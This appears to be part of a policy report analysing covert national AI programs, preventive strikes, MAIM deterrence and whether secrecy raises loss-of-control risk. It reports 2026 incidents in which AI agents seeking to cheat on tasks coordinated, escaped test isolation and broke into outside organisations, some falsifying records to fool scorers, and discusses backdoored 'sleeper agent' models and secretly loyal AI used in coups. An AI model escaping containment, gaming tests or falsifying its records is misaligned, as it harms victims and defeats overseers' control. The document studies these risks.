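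These models assume that each government weighs costs and benefits as a single decision-maker, expects a large and fast shift in power, and thinks an attack could stop it. Leaders may not believe the shift is coming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to start a war over it. The paper also says it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But it does not rule out such an attack, particularly if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, because the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

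Either the weaker or the stronger state might attack. A country that was ahead in AI might strike a suspected program to keep its lead. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* considers both wars that states start to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves and wars they start to deny those advantages to rivals.

### How strong does a suspicion have to be?

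In the simplest model, an attack makes sense when p × L > C, where p is the probability that the hidden program exists, L is the loss it would cause if nobody stopped it, and C is the loss from attacking, including any retaliation. An attack can fail, so a more realistic model multiplies L by s, the chance that the attack would stop an existing program. An attack is then justified only if p is greater than C / (s × L).

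The table applies this formula with L set at 100. The costs and chances of success are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on the target and the kind of attack.

| Response | Cost | Chance of success | Suspicion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet cyberattack | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| Missile strike on a state without nuclear weapons | 15 | 75% | 20% |
| Missile strike on a nuclear rival | 45 | 50% | 90% |
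| Missile strike on a nuclear rival, guessing at the location | 45 | 10% | No suspicion is enough |

Mueller argues that protecting a target deters an attacker only if attacking takes effort or carries risk, and some ways of attacking AI development involve very little of either. A government might therefore start sabotaging a rival's computers on a suspicion far too weak to justify a missile strike.

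Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new intelligence should change a government's suspicion. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has a hidden program. Its intelligence service combines satellite images, chip records and informants' reports into a single alarm. The alarm goes off for 80% of countries that have a hidden program and 10% of countries that don't.

In 1,000 such situations, 50 would involve a real program, and the alarm would catch 40 of them. It would also go off by mistake in 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be correct, so an alarm raises the government's suspicion from 5% to about 30%. If the alarm stays silent, suspicion falls to about 1.2%, because only 10 of the 865 silent cases would involve a program.

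If the chance of a hidden program is 30%, the government in the table would strike a country without nuclear weapons but not a nuclear rival. The strike would be rational according to the formula, but 70% of the time the target would have no program. If the government followed the same policy in all 1,000 cases, it would attack 95 innocent countries to stop at most 40 programs.

Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching every program. If the alarm caught all 50 programs but still had a 10% false-alarm rate, it would raise suspicion only to about 34%. If it still caught 40 but the false-alarm rate fell to 1%, there would be fewer than 10 false alarms, and an alarm would raise suspicion to about 81%.

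Reducing false alarms can lead to fewer attacks or more, depending on how sure a government wants to be before it strikes. A government willing to strike when it is 20% sure would attack about 50 times instead of 135, and most of the attacks avoided would have been mistakes. A more cautious government that wanted to be at least 50% sure would never have struck on the old alarm, but would strike every time the new one went off. In the table, even being 81% sure isn't enough for an attack on a nuclear rival.

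The government's initial suspicion also matters. A government that saw a 1% chance of a hidden program would see only about a 7% chance after the original alarm, while one that started at 20% would reach 67%. Allies could therefore see the same satellite pictures and reasonably disagree about whether to attack. A second alarm would raise the estimate of the government that started at 5% to about 77%, but only if the two alarms were independent. If both relied on the same informant, the second should change the estimate very little.

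Even a country that never cheats would probably set off a false alarm eventually. If the chance of a false alarm is 10% each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one in a decade is about 65%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the chance over a decade is about 10%. Any long agreement therefore needs some way to deal with false alarms before they lead to war.

The formula gives strange results when leaders think the loss would be nearly unlimited. The journalist Ron Suskind reported that after the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to treat a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon as a certainty. A government that applied a 1% threshold to the AI example would attack even when there was no alarm, because its suspicion would still be 1.2%, so intelligence would no longer affect its decision. Fear of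 nuclear retaliation discourages an attack, since it makes the expected harm from attacking almost unlimited too.

Governments can usually also wait for more evidence, an option the formula leaves out. Waiting makes sense if the suspected program is slow and an attack would still work next month. It makes less sense if AI could improve dramatically in a few weeks, or if the operators might move their chips.

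### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the temptation to attack a rival's AI program could discourage states from racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The name echoes mutually assured destruction, but sabotage is meant to stop the dangerous system from being finished, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack.

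*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that states have reason to interfere with a rival's pursuit of superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it. Russia, for example, would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully, according to the paper. Rivals also have the means to interfere, because frontier AI needs data centers that cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most AI labs is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile. An attempt at dominance looks much less attractive if every state expects its rivals to wreck it.

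The threatened sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might first secretly degrade a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. The main red line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement.

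Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already drifting toward MAIM, but they don't expect it to be stable without work. They want governments to tell each other which activities would trigger sabotage, build data centers far from cities so an attack would kill fewer people, and let inspectors check what the computers are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against heavily fortifying AI facilities, because rivals could see that as preparation for a bid for dominance. They hope MAIM would last long enough for states to agree on something more reliable.

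Delaney breaks the prediction into three parts, and estimates about a 70% chance of the first, that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, Delaney gives about a 60% chance that China will sabotage American AI seriously enough to delay it by at least six months. If China does that, there is about a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. These are one analyst's judgments, but they suggest that someone who takes MAIM seriously can still think it will probably fail.

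Sabotage might not do enough damage to deter anyone. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a developer whose training run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the few tabletop exercises the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects down. The prospect of a delay may not deter a state that thinks it could win lasting dominance.

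Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. The threat of sabotage could push a state away from the riskiest methods or force it to spend money on protection. If a state kept going despite repeated warnings, others would learn that it was determined to dominate them. This argument is reasonable for a project everyone can see, but a state can't respond to the progress of a project it doesn't know exists.

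### Can rivals see enough?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, focuses on this weakness. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, which could start a war. Or it might miss a new model design that was about to put China far ahead, which could leave the United States at China's mercy.

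Intelligence agencies can easily miss better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025, even though the company was publicly known and had published earlier work. Progress might also become too fast for spies to report it in time. Agencies have to follow many labs, some with work spread over several sites. The spying itself could cause trouble, because an agent who can tell how advanced a rival's model is may also be able to steal it.

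AI Frontiers describes how these uncertainties could reinforce each other. In its scenario, each government expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence. Even a government that isn't close may then want to attack first, because its rival might mistakenly think it is. Assurances about its intentions wouldn't help unless the rival believed them.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken escalation, but they say any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. They also think an intelligence recursion would take months to years in most projections, giving rivals time to respond. And they think fear of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

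MAIM could make the problem worse in one respect, though Hendrycks and Khoja are right that it didn't create it. They expect governments to become more accepting of sabotage as they understand what is at stake. An attack would then do less diplomatic damage to the attacker, so a weaker suspicion would be enough to justify one. Unless visibility also improves, there could be more mistaken attacks.

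Another dispute concerns how clear the red line has to be. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutually assured destruction works partly because a nuclear attack crosses a clear red line. AI research is automated more gradually, and MIRI warns that a state could automate a little more each month without ever taking a step dramatic enough to justify sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja think an imprecise threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Governments could also talk regularly about what worries them and use small acts of sabotage as warnings. These talks and warnings work better when both sides know which project is in dispute. If the accused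 country has no hidden program, its leaders may not understand the warning.

MIRI proposes moving the red line earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which inspectors could monitor more easily than a model's abilities. A state would have to give up some peaceful uses of AI but would get a warning long before AI systems could do their own research. The change would make a new program harder to build but would do little about chips that had already disappeared.

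### Threatening a program nobody can find

A hidden program is the hardest case for MAIM because most sabotage requires a known target. Delaney ranks six kinds of sabotage from least to most severe. The table adds what an attacker would need to know about a hidden program to use each one.

| Form of sabotage | What the attacker would have to know |
|---|---|
| Cyberattack on training runs or data centers | Which network to attack and how to get in |
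| Unattributed damage to cables, power or buildings | Where the site is |
| Killing leading researchers | Who works there |
| Conventional missile strikes | Exactly where the site is |
| Limited nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure | Roughly where the site or its power supply is |
| Nuclear explosions high above the country, to destroy electronics | Which country it is in |

Only the last option, destroying electronics across an entire country, doesn't require finding the program or its staff. It would be an act of nuclear war, so a government could hardly use it when it is 30% sure a program exists, or threaten it convincingly.

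The suspicious state could instead threaten something it can find, such as the rival's declared data centers or its economy. MIRI raises this possibility because MAIM is otherwise circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but they need the inspections to know what to sabotage. Threatening broader targets would avoid this problem, although MIRI calls the approach apparently unprecedented and expects states to resist such blackmail.

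The threat of attack deters a country only if the country can avoid the attack by obeying the agreement. An innocent country can't shut down a program it doesn't have. It could open more buildings to visitors, but a suspicious rival could always say that the program was somewhere else. If the country expects an attack whatever it does, it has little reason to keep obeying the agreement and might start a hidden program for protection.

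The threat of sabotage would also encourage secrecy. Iraq turned to a hidden program after the Osirak attack, and a government whose declared data centers were bombed might similarly spread its remaining chips across secret ones. Hendrycks and Khoja think fortifying AI development would be expensive and would reveal hostile intentions. Successful concealment might also be expensive, but it wouldn't reveal those intentions.

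Deterrence could still work to some extent because the program's leaders can't be sure their secret is safe. Suppose they expect to gain 100 points if the program succeeds and lose 300 if someone discovers it. They should give up if they think the chance of discovery is above 25%. Rivals can deter them without knowing where the program is, as long as they have a serious chance of finding it and can threaten a punishment that would still hurt after years of hidden progress.

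### What governments did in three earlier cases

In July 1963, while the United States was considering an attack on China's nuclear program, President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes, covert sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan.

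American officials already knew that China's nuclear program existed, so they mainly debated the benefits and risks of attacking it. A 1964 State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. It also found that the United States might not have located every important site and that an attack would probably only delay the program. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb the following month.

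Their doubts about the intelligence were justified. The United States had been photographing China from satellites and spy planes, and analysts had correctly identified the test site. But they expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and thought a test in 1964 was unlikely. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant that they thought hadn't made enough for a bomb. An attack based on their analysis might have missed an essential part of the program.

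Israel had a much easier target in 2007. Its intelligence service obtained photographs, reportedly from a Syrian official's computer, of the inside of a building in the Syrian desert. They showed a nuclear reactor under construction that closely resembled one in North Korea. The building stood by itself, and Syria had no nuclear weapons. Israeli leaders wanted to attack before the reactor started operating, because bombing it after that could spread radioactive material.

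The United States saw much the same evidence as Israel, but President Bush declined to bomb the building and suggested diplomacy instead. American intelligence agencies were highly confident that it was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, partly because they hadn't found a plant to extract plutonium from the fuel. Israel, which was much closer and had more to lose if the suspicion was right, destroyed the reactor on September 6.

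Israel then said nothing publicly, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid retaliating. He did not retaliate, and he denied that the building had been a reactor, but the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that it very likely had been. The attack appears to have ended the project, but it depended on photographs that almost ruled out an innocent explanation and on a single exposed building as a target. A secret AI program might not offer such clear evidence or such a target.

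The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows what can happen when a government is wrong about whether a program exists. American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of either kind of weapon and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. The war killed well over 100,000 Iraqis and about 4,500 American troops.

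American officials had some reason to be highly suspicious from the start, because Iraq had deceived inspectors before 1991. But several pieces of evidence that seemed to support their suspicion were weak. Some analysts thought Iraq had bought aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, but specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for rockets. Claims about mobile germ-weapons laboratories relied heavily on one Iraqi defector in Germany, who later admitted that he had lied. Analysts gave his story to policymakers in several reports, which repeated the same warning rather than adding new evidence.

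United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and made hundreds of visits. Two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. In the Bayesian example, the absence of an alarm sharply reduces suspicion because the alarm catches 80% of programs. But many American officials assumed that Iraq could hide weapons so well that inspectors would find nothing even if it had them. If they had been right, the inspectors' failure to find weapons would not have been evidence that Iraq had none. A country accused of running a small AI program would have the same difficulty clearing itself, because inspectors could easily miss a program that small.

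Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, had also kept his position ambiguous, partly because he didn't want Iran to think he was defenseless. A government that had abandoned an AI program might do the same if rumors that the program still existed frightened its enemies.

Debs and Monteiro use Iraq to illustrate their model, and much of the case fits. The United States couldn't directly observe a weapons program, feared the consequences of missing one, and thought it could win a war quickly. But some American leaders had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam, and the September 11 attacks had made them less willing to live with threats. It is hard to know whether better intelligence about weapons would have prevented the invasion.

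The losses an attacker expected seem to explain more about these three decisions than the strength of the evidence does. The United States was certain that China had a nuclear program and left it alone, but it invaded Iraq over programs that didn't exist. China was vast and had a powerful ally in the Soviet Union, though their relations were getting worse, while Iraq was weak after a lost war and years of sanctions. If the same pattern held for AI, a suspected program in a small country without nuclear weapons would be in much more danger of attack than one in the United States or China, even if the evidence against it were weaker.

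### Responding without an attack

American officials found other ways to respond to China's bomb. Two weeks before the test, Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that China might soon conduct one, which made it less of a shock. Afterwards, President Johnson publicly promised support to countries that faced nuclear blackmail. The United States also worked with the Soviet Union on the treaty that limited the spread of nuclear weapons. These steps reduced the damage that American leaders had expected from the bomb, even though China kept it.

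A government that suspected a rival of hiding an AI program could start by privately asking for an explanation and sharing part of its evidence. This would give an innocent country a chance to correct a mistake, such as a misread building permit or chip order. Sharing evidence could also help a guilty rival work out how its program had been discovered, so the government would probably avoid revealing its best sources. It could then publicly accuse the rival or stop selling it chips and specialized equipment. Any agreed right to inspect the site would help at this stage.

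Meanwhile, the government could protect itself in case its suspicion was right. It could put more missile submarines to sea, repair weaknesses in its computer networks and prepare to resume AI research. Resuming the research would be riskier. If an alarm leaves the government 30% sure that a hidden program exists, there is a 70% chance that it would be breaking an agreement in response to a program that doesn't exist, and its rival would then have a genuine reason to do the same.

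Mueller groups the ways a suspected country can avert an attack into protecting its AI facilities, threatening to retaliate and reassuring its rival. These can conflict. Hiding data centers makes them harder to hit but makes the owner look guilty, and inviting foreign inspectors reveals targets. He favors measures that avoid this conflict, such as duplicating important facilities and getting better at identifying who is responsible for a covert attack. He also advises countries that lead in AI not to exaggerate its military power to nervous rivals. That may be difficult, because AI companies have strong reasons to play up AI's power to investors.

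Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threatening preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops the idea of resilience further. Inspired by the changes that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry harder to disrupt. A state that can absorb an attack on its AI has less reason to strike first.

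Resilience can also reduce the harm from a rival's hidden program. In the earlier example, a missile strike on a state without nuclear weapons made sense once suspicion reached 20%. If better cyber defenses and harder-to-find submarines cut the expected loss from the program in half, that threshold would rise to 40%. A government that was 30% suspicious after an alarm would then no longer be justified in striking, and could keep looking for better evidence.

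## Would secrecy make loss of control more likely?

A hidden program could go badly wrong even if no rival found it. If its operators began to lose control of their AI, they would have to notice and respond without most of the outside help that a known company gets. No covert program is known, so the nearest evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026, both found that models they were training or testing had broken into other organizations' computers.

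### The laboratory incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It ran the models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

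OpenAI had missed several chances to catch the problem. Agents had begun leaving each other messages in May, and one of the company's teams noticed some of this activity later that month. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a test of the same kind, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. The leaders handling the outage didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

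Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on July 19, and the next day the two companies discovered they were investigating some of the same stolen credentials. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on July 21.

That admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left them connected. Neither firm had noticed the break-ins, nor had the two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30. Anthropic blames the setup more than the models,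 which mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise, but one model continued its attack after recognizing that its target was real.

OpenAI's review of its past runs found an older breach. On June 18, an agent researching medical spending had obtained non-public data from a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Australian government said the agent had not accessed personal information. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had documented the incident by August 12 but didn't tell the agency responsible until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary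 hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

Outsiders could investigate these incidents only to a limited extent. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. Their review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. The Australian government set up a task force, and WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that an inquiry would also examine why the country's security agencies had missed the breach.

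The table lists the ways in which people discovered or examined the incidents and asks whether each would work for a covert program.

| What happened in 2026 | Could it happen with a covert program? |
|---|---|
| A victim noticed and announced a break-in | Yes, but the victim might never learn who was responsible |
| The developer's monitoring raised an alarm | Yes, if the program had invested in monitoring |
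| The developer and the victim compared evidence | Only if the program revealed itself |
| The developer told victims who had noticed nothing | Very unlikely |
| Another developer searched its own records | Only if news of the accident got out |
| Independent researchers read the agents' records | Only if the state trusted them with the secret |
| Legislators questioned the developer in public | No |

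An escape could also expose the program. Hugging Face's investigation found the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems, and a similar clue might lead a victim to a secret data center. The operators would therefore have a selfish reason to contain their AI well, but also to avoid helping the victim if containment failed.

### How secrecy could raise the risk

A secret program would have fewer people who might notice a problem. Anthropic, its testing partner and at least two of the victims all missed break-ins for days or months, so a small team could easily miss them too. It is less clear how much a larger staff would help. OpenAI had many employees, and some of them saw the warning signs.

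Secret programs also keep staff from seeing each other's work, so that a single spy can reveal only part of it. At OpenAI, information failed to reach the right people even though nobody seems to have been hiding it. The Army withheld information deliberately during the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, and told workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant very little about what they were making. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, a visiting colleague found them storing dangerous amounts of uranium solution because they didn't know that water reduces the quantity needed for a chain reaction. The Army let Feynman explain the physics only after he said that the Los Alamos laboratory couldn't otherwise take responsibility for the plant's safety. Feynman's account is one man's recollection, but together with OpenAI's experience it makes a fairly strong case that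 dividing up information is dangerous.

The leaders of a covert program could become too confident because they might have no outside evaluators to question their conclusions. For example, in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

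Even so, outside evaluation is too new and too limited for anyone to know how many accidents it prevents. In another report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on a document that Anthropic had written. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review but could have vetoed its publication.

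Fear of discovery could make a program's leaders hurry. Suppose six more months of testing would reduce the chance of a disastrous failure from 20% to 10%. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year, the risk of discovery during those six months is about 5%, and the overall chance of success rises from 80% to 85%. If the chance of discovery is 30% a year, the six-month risk is about 16% and the chance of success falls to 75%, so leaders who cared only about success would skip the testing.

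Leaders would choose differently if they also cared about the harm from a disaster. If they thought a disaster would be even half as bad as success would be good, and they would lose only the program if discovered, the testing would be worthwhile in both cases. Haste is therefore most likely when leaders underestimate the danger or face severe punishment if caught. This argument is plausible, but there is no direct evidence of how a covert AI program would behave.

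A program short of chips might also use too few of them for safety. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI now uses a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power to make its models behave as intended. It also uses about 7,000 chips to search old records for misbehavior. The building beside the smelter has only ten thousand chips. It would have far fewer records to search, but setting aside even 12% of its chips would leave 1,200 fewer for catching up with the overt frontier. However, Kwon said OpenAI's percentage had risen substantially, so OpenAI had previously used a smaller share for this work despite having far more chips.

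Because any employee could become an informant, the program's managers would have an extra reason to rely on AI, perhaps even to check other AI systems. The researchers at OpenAI had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable." They also found that some of OpenAI's agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the records they evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. The agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, but human overseers would depend on the same kind of record. This is good evidence that AI systems can interfere with supervision, though not that a program with fewer staff would necessarily fail to notice.

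The best-supported risk of secrecy is that it would deprive others of warnings. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents. Public criticism seems to have helped too. After the Medicare affair, OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A hidden program could learn from these reports while publishing none of its own, so its secrecy would mostly harm others.

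### An accident inside a secret program

The 1979 anthrax release from the secret Soviet biological weapons program at Sverdlovsk shows that a government can conceal an accident while it is killing people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the program who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers removed a clogged air filter and nobody recorded this in the log, so the next shift started the equipment without a filter. Alibek heard the story secondhand, so some details may be wrong.

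Officials didn't tell local doctors what had escaped, and the doctors suspected pneumonia in many of the first patients until an autopsy pointed to anthrax. The authorities then falsely blamed contaminated meat. They eventually distributed antibiotics and vaccines, but some people fell ill weeks after the release, so an immediate, honest warning might have saved lives.

The KGB confiscated hospital records. Two pathologists hid tissue samples and notes but could not use them in a scientific paper until 1993. Meanwhile, according to Alibek, the Soviet government moved its anthrax production to a larger plant in Kazakhstan.

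Britain responded more openly to a laboratory accident the year before. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease and died. Health officials vaccinated hundreds of her contacts, and the government published the findings of an inquiry into the laboratory. Over the next few years, laboratories around the world gave up their stocks of the virus until only two officially had any.

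Openness didn't prevent the Birmingham accident, and someone in an ordinary factory could also forget to record a missing filter. The two cases are better evidence about what happens after an accident than about how often accidents occur. Delay might also matter more with AI. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk didn't spread from person to person, but an escaped AI system might copy itself to other computers while its operators decided whether to tell anyone.

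### Why a hidden program might be safer

A hidden program might keep its AI better isolated than a commercial company does. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments. OpenAI's agents and Anthropic's models caused damage because they could reach the internet. A covert program could have no physical connection to the internet, which would also stop foreign intelligence services from noticing its traffic.

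Physical isolation can fail. Stuxnet got into an isolated Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a removable drive, and an AI program would also need to bring in data and software. Isolation does little to protect the operators from an AI that misleads them or sabotages their research. It would also end, at least in part, when the state started using the AI for cyberattacks or military planning.

A smaller program would probably also have fewer accidents because it would run its AI less often. The six runs that Anthropic found were about one in every 23,500. At that rate, a program that ran 5,000 tests would have about a 19% chance of at least one break-in, while one that ran as many tests as Anthropic would almost certainly have one. The rate comes from one faulty setup, so it wouldn't apply exactly to another laboratory.

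Fewer copies would also have fewer chances to cooperate. At OpenAI, agents shared discoveries and pooled their work to achieve things that none could have achieved alone. The smelter building might be able to run about 1,500 AI researchers. That is fewer than the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but more than the 1,200 that used the message board. A program would have to be much smaller than that for its size to be very reassuring.

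A hidden program might also never build an AI so dangerous that losing control of it would be a catastrophe. If it took ten or fifteen years to build one, its staff could use any safety methods that open researchers had published in the meantime. Those methods would help only if the staff had the time and computing power to apply them, and if they worked on the program's kind of system.

Companies that compete openly also have reasons to hurry. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, even though its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this kind of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, teams can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions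 determine the chance of disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, and so can better information about each other's capabilities. For example, a team that knows it is only slightly behind knows that taking slightly fewer precautions could put it ahead.

So secrecy could make some races safer. But a program violating an agreement would know roughly how advanced its rivals' declared AI was, while they would know nothing about the program's AI. It would have little reason to race if its rivals had stopped, and if they were still advancing, it would know how far it had to go.

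Secrecy can also keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that publishing what had accelerated the company's research "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

A program can also have independent overseers without telling the public about them. In 1990, three physicists with access to classified information reviewed the safety of American nuclear weapons for Congress and recommended changes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes similar oversight for a government AI program. The program would have a board that could block new training runs, an internal audit team, and protected ways for staff to raise concerns. An emergency channel would take warnings directly to the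 most senior decision-makers. When the American government built such a channel for intelligence reports in 1959, the time reports took to reach the White House fell within a year from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Hastings-Woodhouse has in mind a program that Congress knows about, since legislation would give the board its authority. This kind of oversight would be much harder to set up in a program that broke an international agreement, because each additional auditor or board member could reveal the program. Its leaders could still appoint a few trusted critics, but they might choose people who were unlikely to object.

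Secrecy is likely to increase the risk of losing control when a program is close to the frontier, connected to outside networks, and run by leaders who fear discovery more than failure. It may reduce the risk when the program is small, far behind the frontier, and physically isolated, and when people in it have the authority to stop it.

The answer also depends on what would happen without the program. A careful hidden program might be safer than several companies racing each other. But if an agreement had stopped everyone else, even a fairly careful hidden program would add a risk that otherwise wouldn't exist. The second comparison matters more for the program beside the smelter, because it can continue only by breaking such an agreement.

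### Could a small group take control?

A program whose AI obeyed every order could still endanger the state that built it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate. If AI systems and robots could do those jobs, a leader would need far fewer supporters.

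Such a leader could openly make the systems loyal to one person, perhaps by training military robots to obey the head of state even when an order was illegal. The loyalty could also be secret, so that an AI appears to serve the public but actually serves someone else. In Forethought's account of how this could spread, the head of an AI project replaces most of the staff with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successors, until some of them are running weapons for an army that doesn't know whom they serve.

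Researchers have shown that an AI can hide a trained behavior. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior. The trigger was deliberately simple, and inserting security flaws is far from planning to overthrow a government, but the result supports Forethought's concern that ordinary tests might miss a secret loyalty.

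A small group could also have exclusive access to AI that was better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. The group might use it to build new weapons or take over military robots already in service. It might not need to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

Secrecy strengthens this part of the argument most. Executives at a known company would have to arrange exclusive access to the best AI, whereas access in a covert program is exclusive from the start. The few people who knew about the program would be used to keeping secrets, and AI would have replaced some of the employees who might have objected. Courts, journalists and most legislators couldn't challenge a use of AI they had never heard of. Forethought also warns that secret loyalties would be especially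 hard to find if a project were far ahead of its overseers technologically, and a hidden program might have hardly any overseers.

Hiding the program would also make some kinds of coup harder. A loyal AI workforce gives a leader control of the army or the civil service only if it does the work of soldiers and officials, and replacing thousands of them would be difficult to hide. Forethought thinks a leading AI company might be able to run millions or even billions of human-level systems by 2030. A hidden program with 500,000 H100e might run tens of thousands. Those systems might be enough to find software flaws or plan a conspiracy, but they couldn't replace a government. Forethought's argument is about AI far more capable than the systems that existed when it was published in 2025, and no one has yet carried out such a coup.

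A head of state would have good reason to worry about the program's director too. Rulers who fear coups often create rival security forces to watch each other, and they might do the same with AI by giving a second agency access to the models. This would make a takeover harder, but more people would know about the program.

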